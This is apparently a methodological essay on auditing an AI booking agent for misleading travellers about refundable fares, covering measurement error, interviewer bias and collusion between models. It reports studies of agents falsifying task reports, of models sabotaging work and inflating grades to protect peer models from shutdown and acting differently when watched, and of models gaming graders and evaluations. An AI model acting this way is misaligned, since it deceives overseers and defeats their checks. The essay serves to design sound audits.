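In a belief audit, the same distortion would make groups look more alike than they are. Travellers who are sure of a refund would report a lower chance of getting one than they believe, and travellers who know there isn't one would report a higher chance. Danz and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated an earlier study about competition. As in the original study, men were more overconfident than women when participants weren't given details of the reward, but this gap was missing when they were given the details.

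An auditor who pays for credences should therefore tell travellers that honesty gives them the best chance and offer the payment formula only on request. Of the 60 students who didn't get the details, one asked for them. Online, though, paying for accuracy also rewards travellers for looking up the fare conditions before answering. Payment may also be unnecessary. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which elaborate payment rules did not always produce better data than simply asking. When travellers can easily look up a ticket's conditions, simply asking is probably better.

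### From flagged answers to an estimate

Suppose the interviewer flags 30% of the agent's users and 18% of the comparison group as wrongly expecting a refund. The agent seems to have raised the rate by 12 percentage points, but the interviewer makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of the people who hold the false belief and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. Some wrong flags are likely in practice, if only because of the acquiescence reported in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*.

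If $x$ is the share of people who really hold the belief, the share the interviewer flags is $0.8x + 0.1(1-x)$. Solving for $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{\text{share flagged} - 0.1}{0.8 - 0.1}$$

This is 0.20 / 0.70, or about 29%, for the agent's users and 0.08 / 0.70, or about 11%, for the comparison group. The agent's effect is therefore about 17 points, not 12. Mistakes of this kind always shrink the difference between the groups, here to 70% of its true size.

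The table shows what happens in groups of 1,000 people. The last column is a group in which only 5% hold the belief.

| | Agent's users | Comparison group | Group where 5% hold the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really hold the false belief | 286 | 114 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 229 | 91 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 71 | 89 | 95 |
| Flagged in total | 300 | 180 | 135 |
| Share of flagged people who hold the belief | 76% | 51% | 30% |

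The auditor has to estimate the 80% and the 10%. One way, borrowed from Danz and colleagues, is to interview people whose beliefs are known. Some people could read the terms of an invented airline that gives refunds, and others the terms of one that gives credits. After they pass a short quiz on the terms, the interviewer talks to them without knowing which version they read. But a belief someone has just been quizzed on is probably clearer than one picked up while skimming a chat, so the interviewer may do better in this test than in the audit.

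The estimated effect doesn't depend much on the rate of wrong flags. If that rate is really 15%, the corrected figures fall from 29% and 11% to 23% and 5%, but the difference only changes from 17 points to 18. An auditor can therefore be more confident about how much the agent changed the rate of false beliefs than about the rate itself.

The correction also magnifies chance variation. With 500 interviews in each group, the 12-point difference has a 95% interval of about 7 to 17 points. After the correction, the interval is about 10 to 25 points, even if the auditor knows the interviewer's error rates exactly.

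### What one flagged traveller can show

In the group where 5% hold the false belief, about 70% of the flagged people don't hold it. The interviewer is no less accurate than before, but so many people lack the belief that the small share of them wrongly flagged outnumbers the real cases. Interviewing the flagged people again would help a lot if the second interviewer's mistakes were independent of the first's, since about 77% of those flagged twice would then hold the belief. In practice, the gain would probably be smaller, because someone who misunderstood a question the first time will often misunderstand it again.

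Among the agent's users, 76% of those flagged do expect a refund, but many of them would have expected one anyway. Judging by the comparison group, about 114 of the 286 users with the false belief would have held it without the agent, so the agent induced it in about 170. The interviewer flags 80% of these, and they make up roughly 137 of the 300 people it flags. An auditor who told each flagged traveller that the agent had misled them would be wrong more often than right.

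(The true number of induced beliefs could be higher than 170. If the agent also corrected 30 people who would otherwise have expected a refund, it must have misled about 200 to produce the same difference.)

The method is therefore much better suited to making estimates about groups than to judging individual cases. An airline can use it to decide whether to keep an agent in service, or to find out whether a new version misleads more people than the old one. It shouldn't use a flag from an interview to decide who gets compensation. For that, it would have to look at what the agent wrote to each traveller and what the traveller did as a result.

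### When the interviewer treats the groups differently

The correction works only if the interviewer makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups. Suppose the agent has no effect, and 11.4% of people in each group expect a refund. The interviewer knows who used the agent and presses those people harder about refunds, so it wrongly flags 20% of the agent's users who don't hold the belief, but only 10% of the people in the comparison group who don't hold it. It then flags 27% of the agent's users and 18% of the comparison group. The correction turns this gap into an apparent effect of almost 13 points, all of which comes from the interviewer. An interviewer that went easier on the agent's users could hide a real effect.

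It is hard to keep the interviewer from knowing who used the agent, because people will tell it ("The chatbot said it was flexible"). It helps if the interviewer uses fixed wording for its questions until it has recorded the traveller's credence and choice, and asks about sources only afterwards. Someone who doesn't know which group each traveller was in can then classify the open answers, once any mention of the agent has been removed.

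The groups can also get different interviews without anyone intending it. Fresh and Shin's point about conversations also applies to the interview, since the respondent helps determine what the interviewer asks next. Travellers who have just read "flexible" in a chat are more likely to use the word, so an interviewer that improvises will ask more of them what they mean by it. Answering that question gives them another chance to form or drop the belief that they can get a refund.

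### Was the agent deceptive?

Even if the auditor has done all this properly and the agent does raise the share of people who expect a refund by 17 points, that doesn't prove deception. The agent may have written "If you cancel, you receive the full value of your ticket as travel credit", and many people may have stopped reading at "full value". In that case they misread a true statement, though the airline would still want to change the sentence, because fewer people misunderstand the web page. The airline's database may also have listed the ticket as refundable, and the agent passed this on.

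To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs a record of what the agent had seen and done before it wrote to the traveller. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to check agents' reports on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or sorting email. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted searches and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted all the emails it was supposed to. The paper calls an explicit false claim like this *falsification*. *Concealment* means leaving out an important fact that the agent knew and should have reported, and *equivocation* means using evasive wording about a problem it had noticed. An agent that honestly reports a failure doesn't count as deceptive.

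By these definitions, how to classify the booking agent's answer depends largely on whether it had opened the fare conditions. If it had read "credit only" and then answered a question about refunds with "Don't worry, it's a flexible ticket", that looks like equivocation. If it never opened the conditions, it can't have concealed them, although it was careless not to check. A record of what the agent read and wrote can't replace the interviews, because an agent may write something false that no user believes.

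Zhang and colleagues judge only what agents report, not what they intend. To test for intent, Smith and colleagues recommend in their paper on deception detectors putting a model in slightly different situations to see how its behaviour changes. An auditor could tell the booking agent that a traveller already knows the ticket gives only a credit, or that the airline earns the same from every fare, and see whether it still calls the ticket "flexible". If it uses the word mainly when a misunderstanding would help sell the ticket, the case for deception is much stronger.

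## Could the interviewer favour the agent it is checking?

Suppose the booking agent misleads a traveller about the flexible ticket, and the interviewer, which is also a language model, reports no problem. People might suspect collusion, but they use that word for at least five different things. From the least to the most deliberate, these are:

- The two models make the same mistake. Both take "flexible" to mean "refundable", so the interviewer sees nothing wrong with the traveller's answer.
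- The interviewer prefers text like its own. It finds the agent's message clear because it would have written something similar.
- The interviewer defers to the agent. The agent reported that it had explained the fare conditions, and the interviewer accepts this.
- The company that runs the interviewer gains from a good result, which affects the questions, the model or what the company publishes.
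- The two models coordinate to hide the traveller's mistake.

Of the five, only coordination is strictly collusion, but any of them can hide the same false belief, and the audit's figures would look the same whichever one did. The evidence below is indirect, because none of the studies had an AI interview an agent's users about what the agent had led them to believe.

### When both models make the same mistake

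An interviewer that hasn't seen the fare conditions has to judge answers by its general knowledge. If it learned in training that flexible tickets are refundable, "I'd get my money back" sounds correct to it.

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

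Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but using another company's model doesn't guarantee different errors. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

Kim and colleagues then had some of the models mark the others, using the marker's own answers as the key. The markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they shared, and underrated more accurate models, because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong. An interviewer that misunderstood the ticket could similarly flag a traveller who understood it.

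Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern when models answered in their own words. Nine models judged the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The researchers measured how similar each judge was to each model it judged, using the formula

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

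Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on about 81% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 90.5%, their similarity is 0.095 / 0.19 = 0.5.

The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the similar models were also more accurate, but after controlling for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

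Models also make the same mistakes in other subjects. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, so an auditor who adds more interviewing models may gain little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

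These results come from models answering exam questions or making forecasts, with no human respondent, so they may not apply to interviews. An interviewer that has the fare conditions in its prompt should also make far fewer of these mistakes than one that relies on memory, but it would still share the agent's mistake if both used the same outdated database.

### What shared errors do to the count

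Suppose the agent makes ten factual mistakes about its tickets, and each gives 20 travellers a false belief, for a total of 200. If the interviewer shares six of the ten mistakes, it can flag at most 80 of the 200 false beliefs, or 40%. In general, if the interviewer shares a fraction $s$ of the mistakes and catches a fraction $d$ of the false beliefs that the other mistakes cause, the share it flags is

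$$(1-s)\,d$$

With $s = 0.6$ and the 80% detection rate from the previous section, this is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. Questioning ten times as many users won't raise this figure, only make the estimate more precise, and an auditor may then trust it more.

The limit could also be well below 40%. Mistakes that two models share are probably the more plausible ones, so travellers will easily believe them too. If each of the six shared mistakes misleads 30 people and each of the other four misleads only 5, there are still 200 cases in total, but the interviewer can flag at most 20 of them, or 10%.

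(The 60% in this example is not the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, which covers only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose an interviewer knows the right answer to half of the questions the agent gets wrong, and gives the agent's wrong answer to 60% of the rest. It then shares 30% of the agent's mistakes, and the limit is 70%.)

A comparison group doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. In the previous section's example, 286 of 1,000 users of the agent wrongly expected a refund, compared with 114 of 1,000 people who read a web page. If everyone else correctly expected a credit, an interviewer that treated the refund as real would instead flag those 714 agent users and 886 web page readers. The agent would then appear to have reduced false beliefs by 17 percentage points, although it had increased them by 17.

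A person should therefore check the answer key against the fare conditions before the interviews begin. If a model writes the questions, someone should also look for missing ones, because a model that treats refunds as normal may leave out questions about them.

### Preferring text like its own

When a model judges several texts, it may rate its own more highly than they deserve, which researchers call *self-preference*. It may favour its own style or be unable to detect flaws in its own work. The second possibility matters because even the best models still make mistakes in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do in their jobs. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

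A model can miss a flaw in its own work, as happened in an earlier round of the same project. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so that 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A model that overlooks a flaw while doing the work will probably overlook it again when judging the result. If so, self-preference is partly an extreme form of shared error, because a model judging its own work has all the blind spots it had when doing it.

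The strength of the bias varies a lot. In *UDA* (2025), it ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of test questions, with a negative figure meaning that a model rated its own answers lower than other judges did. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* and found that more capable models were no less biased and sometimes more so, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models rate stories and found that they favoured those from their own model family only slightly.

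What the judge knows about the author may also matter. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier research in which models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling a text as the judge's own or as someone else's also biases the judgment. An auditor therefore has a reason not to tell the interviewer which model the agent runs on.

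In these studies, the models judged finished work, whereas an interviewer mostly reads what the traveller writes. Self-preference could still matter if the traveller repeats the agent's phrases, such as "full flexibility if your plans change", or if the interviewer reads the agent's messages to decide what to ask about. It might then judge a sentence to be clear when many people misunderstood it. If the interviewer sees none of the agent's messages, as in the previous section's design, self-preference is probably a minor problem.

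### Taking the agent's word for it

An agent may write a short report after each booking, such as "Customer informed of fare conditions." If the interviewer receives this report, it may ask, "The agent explained the conditions to you. Do you remember what happens if you cancel?" The interviewer is then assuming that the agent explained the conditions, which is what the audit should find out. If the traveller answers "I'd get a refund", they seem to have forgotten what the agent told them, and the interviewer may record the mistake as the traveller's.

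Such reports can be false. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an agent claimed to have deleted emails when it had deleted none. A traveller can also pass on the agent's account without meaning to, for example by saying "It told me it had checked everything." An interviewer that accepts this and moves on has deferred to the agent without seeing its report.

No study seems to have tested whether an AI interviewer defers to an agent's account of a conversation. The closest evidence is about deference to people. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave models the same policy questions but varied the description of the person asking. That person was a university researcher auditing AI models, an employee of a progressive or conservative think tank, or a self-described progressive Democrat or conservative Republican. The answers partly reflected the model's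 inference about who was asking.

This is fairly weak evidence about belief audits, because the models were answering questions about politics and were not given another model's report. But it suggests that a model's answers depend on who appears to be asking, and an interviewer's prompt often names the organisation the interviewer works for. An interviewer told it is helping the airline's sales team might classify "I'd get something back" more leniently than one told it is helping a consumer group. The auditor could check this by having the same model classify the same answers under both descriptions.

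### A company that questions its own users

A company that provides both the agent and the interviewer has an interest in finding no false beliefs among travellers. This can affect the result even if its staff falsify nothing, because they decide which tickets to ask about, how confident a traveller must be before an error counts, and whether to publish.

The company's interest can also affect the model itself. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) ran a preregistered experiment on 21 models from seven AI companies. They gave the models 206 negative news stories about the companies, asked for their views in 25 ways and scored how favourable the responses were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI responded more favourably about their own company than about the others (p < 0.00001). The study found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

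The score for this bias runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model is always entirely favourable about its own company and entirely unfavourable about all the others. xAI's models scored 0.15, which Finke and Casper consider larger than it sounds, because no usable model could come close to 1. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 read about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, and advised the user to keep their subscription. The researchers selected this unusually favourable response as an illustration, and the advice might be reasonable on its own. Finke and Casper argue that people can't detect such a bias in normal use, because it shows up only in a statistical comparison of many responses.

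The models in this experiment discussed news articles and did not interview anyone, but an interviewer could show the same bias when it decides whether a vague complaint deserves a follow-up question. If it moves on slightly sooner when the complaint is about its own maker's product, the interviews will undercount complaints about that product, even though each interview looks fine on its own. Finke and Casper leave open whether the companies intended the bias, but an auditor needs to correct for it either way.

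Anthropic's large study is the clearest example of a company using its own model to question its own users. Claude conducted the interviews, classified them and picked out representative quotes. Before publication, staff checked the selected quotes for identifying details. If Claude had tended to pass over some kinds of complaint, that check would not have found the missing complaints. Anthropic also announced a follow-up study on whether Claude is making its users' lives better over time. That comes closer to a company auditing its own product than the first study, which was not a belief audit.

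One good reply to this worry is that Anthropic is clearly willing to publish criticism. In the published results, the most common concern was that AI is unreliable (27%), and 19% of people said it had not delivered what they hoped for. Anthropic also published the account of a user in South Korea who had confided in Claude instead of talking to a friend, and lost the friend. In another survey it published, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. However, it would be harder for Anthropic to admit that its own agent had misled a quarter of its customers about something they paid for than to report general distrust of AI companies.

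A company also has access to usage data that outsiders lack. Anthropic compared what people told the interviewer about their use of AI with its own analysis of Claude conversations, and found that the two differed. Its privacy terms for interviews completed after 23 March 2026 allow it to combine a person's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. Such a summary may be too coarse for a belief audit, where the auditor needs to know whether the agent wrote "flexible" or "credit only" to a particular traveller. Still, an outside auditor without the company's help would have nothing to compare the answers with.

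With the participants' consent, Anthropic released the transcripts of its first 1,250 interviews, so anyone can check the company's work by counting the leading questions or classifying the answers again. But the transcripts don't show which questions the company decided not to ask. The privacy terms also mention sharing interview data with outside researchers or journalists, but the company decides whether to do so and with whom. Outside researchers would be a better safeguard if they also chose the questions beforehand and could publish the results without the company's approval.

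### Models that protect other models

Some models have acted to protect other models without being told to. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes experiments with eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers gave each model a task and told it about its past interactions with another model. To keep the other model from being shut down, all eight sometimes disobeyed their instructions, for example by introducing errors into their work. They did this even when the other model had been uncooperative, and more often when it had been cooperative, with rates of up to 99%.

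In the experiments closest to an audit, models had to grade other models. Fortune (2026) reports that some of them raised the scores of weak performers to keep them above the shutdown threshold. In some cases, a model appeared to grade accurately when it thought people were watching and changed its behaviour when it thought they weren't. An interviewer that behaved like this could do well in a test on people whose beliefs are known and still be lenient in the real audit.

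It is unclear why the models do this. A second article, Fortune (2026), mentions that they may be imitating the way people protect one another, and quotes the researchers' suggestion of a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". None of these explanations requires the models to have agreed on anything. The favouritism was one-sided, because the model that benefited did not have to do anything. Strictly, collusion would require the booking agent and the interviewer to act on a common understanding, and these experiments are not evidence of that.

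The setting also differed from an interview. The models knew about the other model and what was at stake for it, while an interviewer doesn't need to know what will happen to the agent if the result is bad. The interviewer also talks to a person, whose answers are recorded. If a traveller writes "I'd get my money back" and the interviewer reports no false belief, anyone who reads the transcript can see the contradiction. Leniency is harder to spot if the interviewer never asks about cancelling, which is another reason to fix the main questions beforehand.

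An auditor who finds that the interviewer keeps missing the agent's mistakes should first rule out a shared error, which produces the same pattern as coordination between the models and is much more common. The auditor can check by asking the interviewer, outside any interview, what happens when someone cancels a flexible ticket. If it answers "They get a refund", it probably made the same mistake as the agent. If it answers "They get a credit" but still passes travellers who expect a refund, the auditor needs another explanation. That could be a badly written prompt or deference to the agent's report, so this result wouldn't prove that the models coordinated.

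### When the audit becomes a training target

An airline that finds false beliefs among travellers will want to reduce them. One way is to train the agent on the audit, with a penalty for every false belief the interviewer flags. The agent can then improve its score by informing travellers better, but also by leaving them with false beliefs that the interview doesn't cover. This can happen without the agent planning it, because training reinforces whatever lowers the penalty.

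Suppose a ticket has ten conditions, and 20% of travellers misunderstand each of them, so that the average traveller has two false beliefs. The interviewer asks about four of the conditions. After training, the agent explains these four so well that only 5% of travellers get each one wrong, but it spends less of its message on the other six, which 25% now get wrong. (These numbers are invented.)

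| False beliefs per traveller | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the four conditions in the interview | 0.8 | 0.2 | −75% |
| About the other six | 1.2 | 1.5 | +25% |
| In total | 2.0 | 1.7 | −15% |

The audit shows a 75% improvement, but travellers hold only 15% fewer false beliefs. If the interview leaves out the expensive conditions, such as a credit that expires after 90 days, travellers may lose more money than before.

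The agent may also learn to prepare users for the interview. For example, it could end each conversation with "Remember, cancelling gives you a credit". If the traveller reads this before paying, the audit has worked as intended. If they read it after paying, they will give the interviewer the correct answer but will already have bought the ticket expecting a refund. The penalty would be equally low in both cases, so the training gives the agent no reason to put the reminder before the payment.

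Training the agent on the audit's results is especially harmful if the interviewer is wrong about the facts. Suppose the interviewer wrongly treats flexible tickets as refundable. It will flag travellers who correctly expect a credit. Training then penalises the agent for explaining the credit correctly, and gradually leads it to tell travellers they can get a refund. After enough training, the audit finds almost nothing because the agent and the interviewer make the same mistake.

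Current models show signs of adapting to how people test them. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train AIs to do well on a benchmark, much as schools prepare students for a particular exam. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted (*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). In a small, tentative test, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task measured its behaviour (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). A booking agent that can tell which travellers will be interviewed might take more care with them, so the auditor should wait until the conversations have ended before choosing whom to interview.

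An airline can get some of the same problems without training the agent. If it tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the best audit result, it may choose one that scored well by chance or by being vague where that improves the result. It is safer to use the audit to find a misleading sentence and have a person rewrite it, because that person can see whether the new sentence informs travellers better.

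If the airline does train on the audit, it should keep some questions out of training and use them only for measurement. In the example with ten conditions, an auditor who held back questions about the other six would see the error rate on those questions rise from 20% to 25%, while the rate on the trained questions fell from 20% to 5%.

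## How can the interviewer's influence be measured and reduced?

If an audit finds that 30% of travellers wrongly expect a refund, part of that figure may be due to the interviewer. Survey researchers had the same problem with human interviewers, and in 1946 the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced a design in which each interviewer questions a random part of the sample. The parts then differ only by chance, so if one interviewer records far more false beliefs than the others, the interviewer is the likely cause. Without random assignment, the difference could arise because that interviewer worked during the day, when fewer people with jobs are at home.

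### How much human interviewers matter

The usual measure of these differences is ρ (rho), the share of the total variation in answers that comes from differences between interviewers. If ρ is 0, it makes no difference who asks. When $k$ interviewers each question an equal share of $n$ respondents, the variance of the average answer is

$$\frac{\rho\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

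Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual answers and $m = n/k$ is the number of interviews per interviewer. On the left, the first term comes from the interviewers and shrinks only with more interviewers, while the second comes from the respondents and shrinks with every extra interview. The right-hand side shows that the variance is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if interviewers made no difference.

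A small ρ can have a large effect because interviewers usually conduct many interviews. *The anchoring method*, a paper on estimating interviewer effects (unrelated to anchoring by numbers), gives 35 interviews per interviewer and a ρ of 0.03 as typical values, which together double the variance. Researchers often ignore this. More than 1,000 papers have used a large American telephone survey on health, and hardly any seem to have allowed for interviewer effects. For some questions, such as how people rate their own health, these effects multiplied the variance within a state by ten or more, so standard errors that ignored them were less than a third of the correct size.

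In *Investigating Mode Effects in Interviewer Variances Using Two Representative Multi-mode Surveys*, Yu and Elliott (2024) report that older studies found values of ρ, the share of variation in answers due to interviewers, from 0.005 to 0.102 in face-to-face surveys and from 0.0018 to 0.0184 in telephone surveys run from a call centre. Closer supervision may explain the lower telephone values. The share is much higher for some questions, and in one study interviewers accounted for 30% of the variation in answers to a political question.

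Interviewer effects in a belief audit would probably not be at the low end of the range. Yu and Elliott list open-ended, complex and ambiguous questions among those most exposed to these effects. In a survey about fear of crime, Schnell (2005), in *Separating interviewer and sampling point effects*, found that for most questions, sharing an interviewer made people's answers more alike than sharing a neighbourhood did. The suggested explanation is that people had no firm views on the subject, which let the interviewer influence how they understood the questions. Few travellers have firm views on fare conditions either, so their answers may be open to the same influence.

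### When one model does every interview

Suppose half of 80,508 respondents, the number in Anthropic's large study, give a certain answer. The table shows the standard error of that 50% for several assumed values of ρ. (A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction.)

| Assumed ρ | 400 interviewers, 80,508 interviews | One interviewer, 80,508 interviews | One interviewer, 1,000 interviews |
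|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.2 points | 2.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.01 | 0.3 points | 5.0 points | 5.2 points |
| 0.03 | 0.5 points | 8.7 points | 8.8 points |
| 0.10 | 0.8 points | 15.8 points | 15.9 points |

With a ρ of 0.01, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points for 400 interviewers and about 5 for a single interviewer. The single interviewer's 80,508 interviews are no more precise than 100 interviews by 100 different people. Going from 1,000 interviews to 80,508 hardly helps, because the error from the interviewer doesn't shrink.

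Data from one interviewer can't reveal that interviewer's influence. If the interviewer makes every traveller slightly more likely to say "refund", the answers look exactly like those of travellers who really are more likely to expect one. The usual formula for the standard error ignores interviewers and gives 0.18 points.

The values of ρ in the table are assumptions based on human interviewers. The calculation also treats the model as one draw from a population of interviewers, as though the auditor had picked a model and a prompt at random from all those that could have done the job. Models might differ less than people do, since they can all have the same instructions and none of them gets tired. But in the tests by Wuttke and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5 behaved very differently with the same prompt. (A model's random variation from one interview to the next isn't part of the problem,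 because it averages out.)

Even an accurate ρ would leave out any bias that all the interviewers share. Yu and Elliott analysed a survey in Jordan that randomly assigned people to a face-to-face or a telephone interview. In the face-to-face interviews, 36% said they trusted the government, compared with 53% by telephone. Adding interviewers of either kind would not have closed that gap. An auditor who uses several models has the same problem if the models all make the same error, such as taking "flexible" to mean "refundable".

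A belief audit mainly measures the difference between the agent's users and a comparison group, so an interviewer that adds five points to both groups doesn't change the difference. The interviewer's influence is a bigger problem when an auditor compares two audits that used different interviewers. With a ρ of 0.01 and answers near 50%, the difference between the two audits has a standard error of about 7 points, however many travellers took part.

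### Comparing interviewers

An auditor can measure how much the choice of interviewer matters by randomly assigning travellers to different models, different prompts and a few human interviewers. *SparkMe* did this on a small scale with two AI interviewers. Each interviewed 35 people, five from each of seven professions, so differences between the two sets of interviews couldn't be due to the mix of professions.

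Varying the model and the prompt at the same time is efficient because every interview counts towards both comparisons. If 1,200 travellers are split evenly across three models and two prompts, each of the six combinations gets only 200 travellers, but there are 400 interviews for each model and 600 for each prompt.

The prompt and surrounding software can greatly affect an interview even if the model stays the same. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI interviewers from earlier studies with 450 people and three topics, running all five on GPT-5.4 mini. InterviewGPT tended to repeat a question when it didn't get a full answer, and one respondent complained that it was the sixth time. LLMRoleplay asked specific questions about every topic in the guide and then moved on, and collected the most relevant material. A traveller who is asked the same question about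 refunds six times will probably start to doubt their first answer.

Testing a few models can show that two of them differ, but it takes more models to estimate ρ. *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* found that estimates of ρ from single surveys were unstable even with 30 to 40 interviewers, so it had to pool nine surveys. With four models, the true spread between models could be anywhere from about half to almost four times the observed spread. Even comparing two models takes many interviews. If one flags 30% of 500 travellers and the other flags 24% of another 500, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 to 11.5 percentage points.

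The human interviewers are the most expensive part of this design. Their purpose is to catch errors that the models share, although a difference between humans and models doesn't show which is right.

Another check is to interview some people twice. *Bounding Interviewer Effects* (Dillon, Karlan and Udry, 2026) uses nine household surveys in Africa and the Philippines in which different interviewers went back to a random sample of homes, normally 10%. They asked again about things that shouldn't change within a few weeks, such as the size of the household and its land. The mismatches differed systematically between interviewers and depended on the true value (taking the second answer as true), so a larger sample would not fully average them out. In the paper's preferred model, between 60% and 94% of the variation in answers reflected real differences between households, depending on the question.

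Re-interviewing works less well for beliefs, because the first interview may have changed them. An auditor could still use it to check facts that an interview can't change, such as what the traveller paid, but booking records are a better check on those.

### Separating the agent's effect from the interview's

If an auditor asks travellers about refunds before they use the agent, to learn what they already believe, the question may make them read the agent's messages more carefully. The agent would then seem less misleading than it is for travellers who weren't asked.

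The *Solomon four-group design* can detect this. Researchers in education and health use it to test courses and information materials. *Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training*, for example, used it to test a course on stress for trainee nurses. Only half of the participants take a test beforehand. Half of those tested and half of those not tested then take the course, and everyone takes the test at the end. In a belief audit, the early test is an interview before booking, and using the agent replaces the course. The table shows invented results for the share of travellers who, after booking, wrongly expect a refund.

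| | Used the agent | Read the web page | Agent's apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed before booking | 20% | 11% | +9 points |
| Not interviewed before booking | 30% | 12% | +18 points |

The early interview prevented a third of the false beliefs among the agent's users but made hardly any difference to people who read the web page, which shows that the interview didn't simply teach people the answer. An auditor who had interviewed everybody beforehand would have estimated the agent's effect at 9 points, half its size for ordinary customers.

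*Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults* describes the usual analysis. The researchers first tested whether the effect of their decision aid depended on the early test (an *interaction*). If the effect doesn't depend on it, they can combine all four groups to estimate the effect. A study of what people think medical scientists agree on about cannabis applied the same first step to factual beliefs (*Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*).

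The first step is easy to misread when the groups are small. With 250 travellers in each group, the 9-point interaction in the table has a margin of error slightly above 9 points, so it is not quite statistically significant. An auditor who concluded that the early interview was harmless and combined the groups would understate the agent's effect. With 1,000 travellers in each group, the margin would be less than 5 points.

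Very small groups can also produce a large but implausible interaction. In *The Dual Impact of Pretest Sensitisation*, a programme meant to improve students' reasoning seemed to have a large effect on those who had taken an early test (1.38 standard deviations) and none on the others (−0.20). One of the four groups had only nine students, and among students who didn't take the programme, those who had taken the early test scored lower at the end than those who hadn't. It isn't obvious why an early test would help one group and harm the other, so the groups may have differed from the start.

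The four groups show the effect of an *earlier* interview, but everyone in them still has the final interview. To measure the final interview's effect, the auditor can ask a random group of travellers a single fixed question on a web page, with no interviewer. Suppose 29% of this group expect a refund. If 30% of the interviewed travellers expect one in their first answer and 22% in their last, the first answer is probably sound and the follow-up questions are probably changing people's minds. A single question can still make someone form a belief on the spot, but only its wording remains of the interviewer's influence. The auditor also can't learn from this group where the beliefs came from, so would want to keep it fairly small.

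### Fixed questions and first answers

One way to reduce an interviewer's influence is to fix the wording of its questions in advance. However, an audit that does this may lose some of the benefit of follow-up questions, which are the reason for using an interviewer at all.

Leaving out adaptive follow-ups may lose little on the main questions. When Su and colleagues added an AI's adaptive follow-ups to the answers to ten core questions, their predictions of people's decisions improved by only half a percentage point (95% interval from −1.7 to 2.7). In an experiment with 1,200 people, Barari, Slowinski and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Enhance Survey Interviews*, found that a chatbot's probes made answers more specific and better explained, but no more relevant or complete. Respondents who got the probes rated the survey lower and were more likely to quit. On mobile phones, the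 probes made the experience worse without improving the answers, which matters for an airline whose customers mostly book on their phones.

With fixed wording, a slightly leading question influences everybody in the same direction. To detect this, the auditor can write two or three versions of the main question and assign them at random. A large difference in answers between the versions would suggest that the wording is influencing them.

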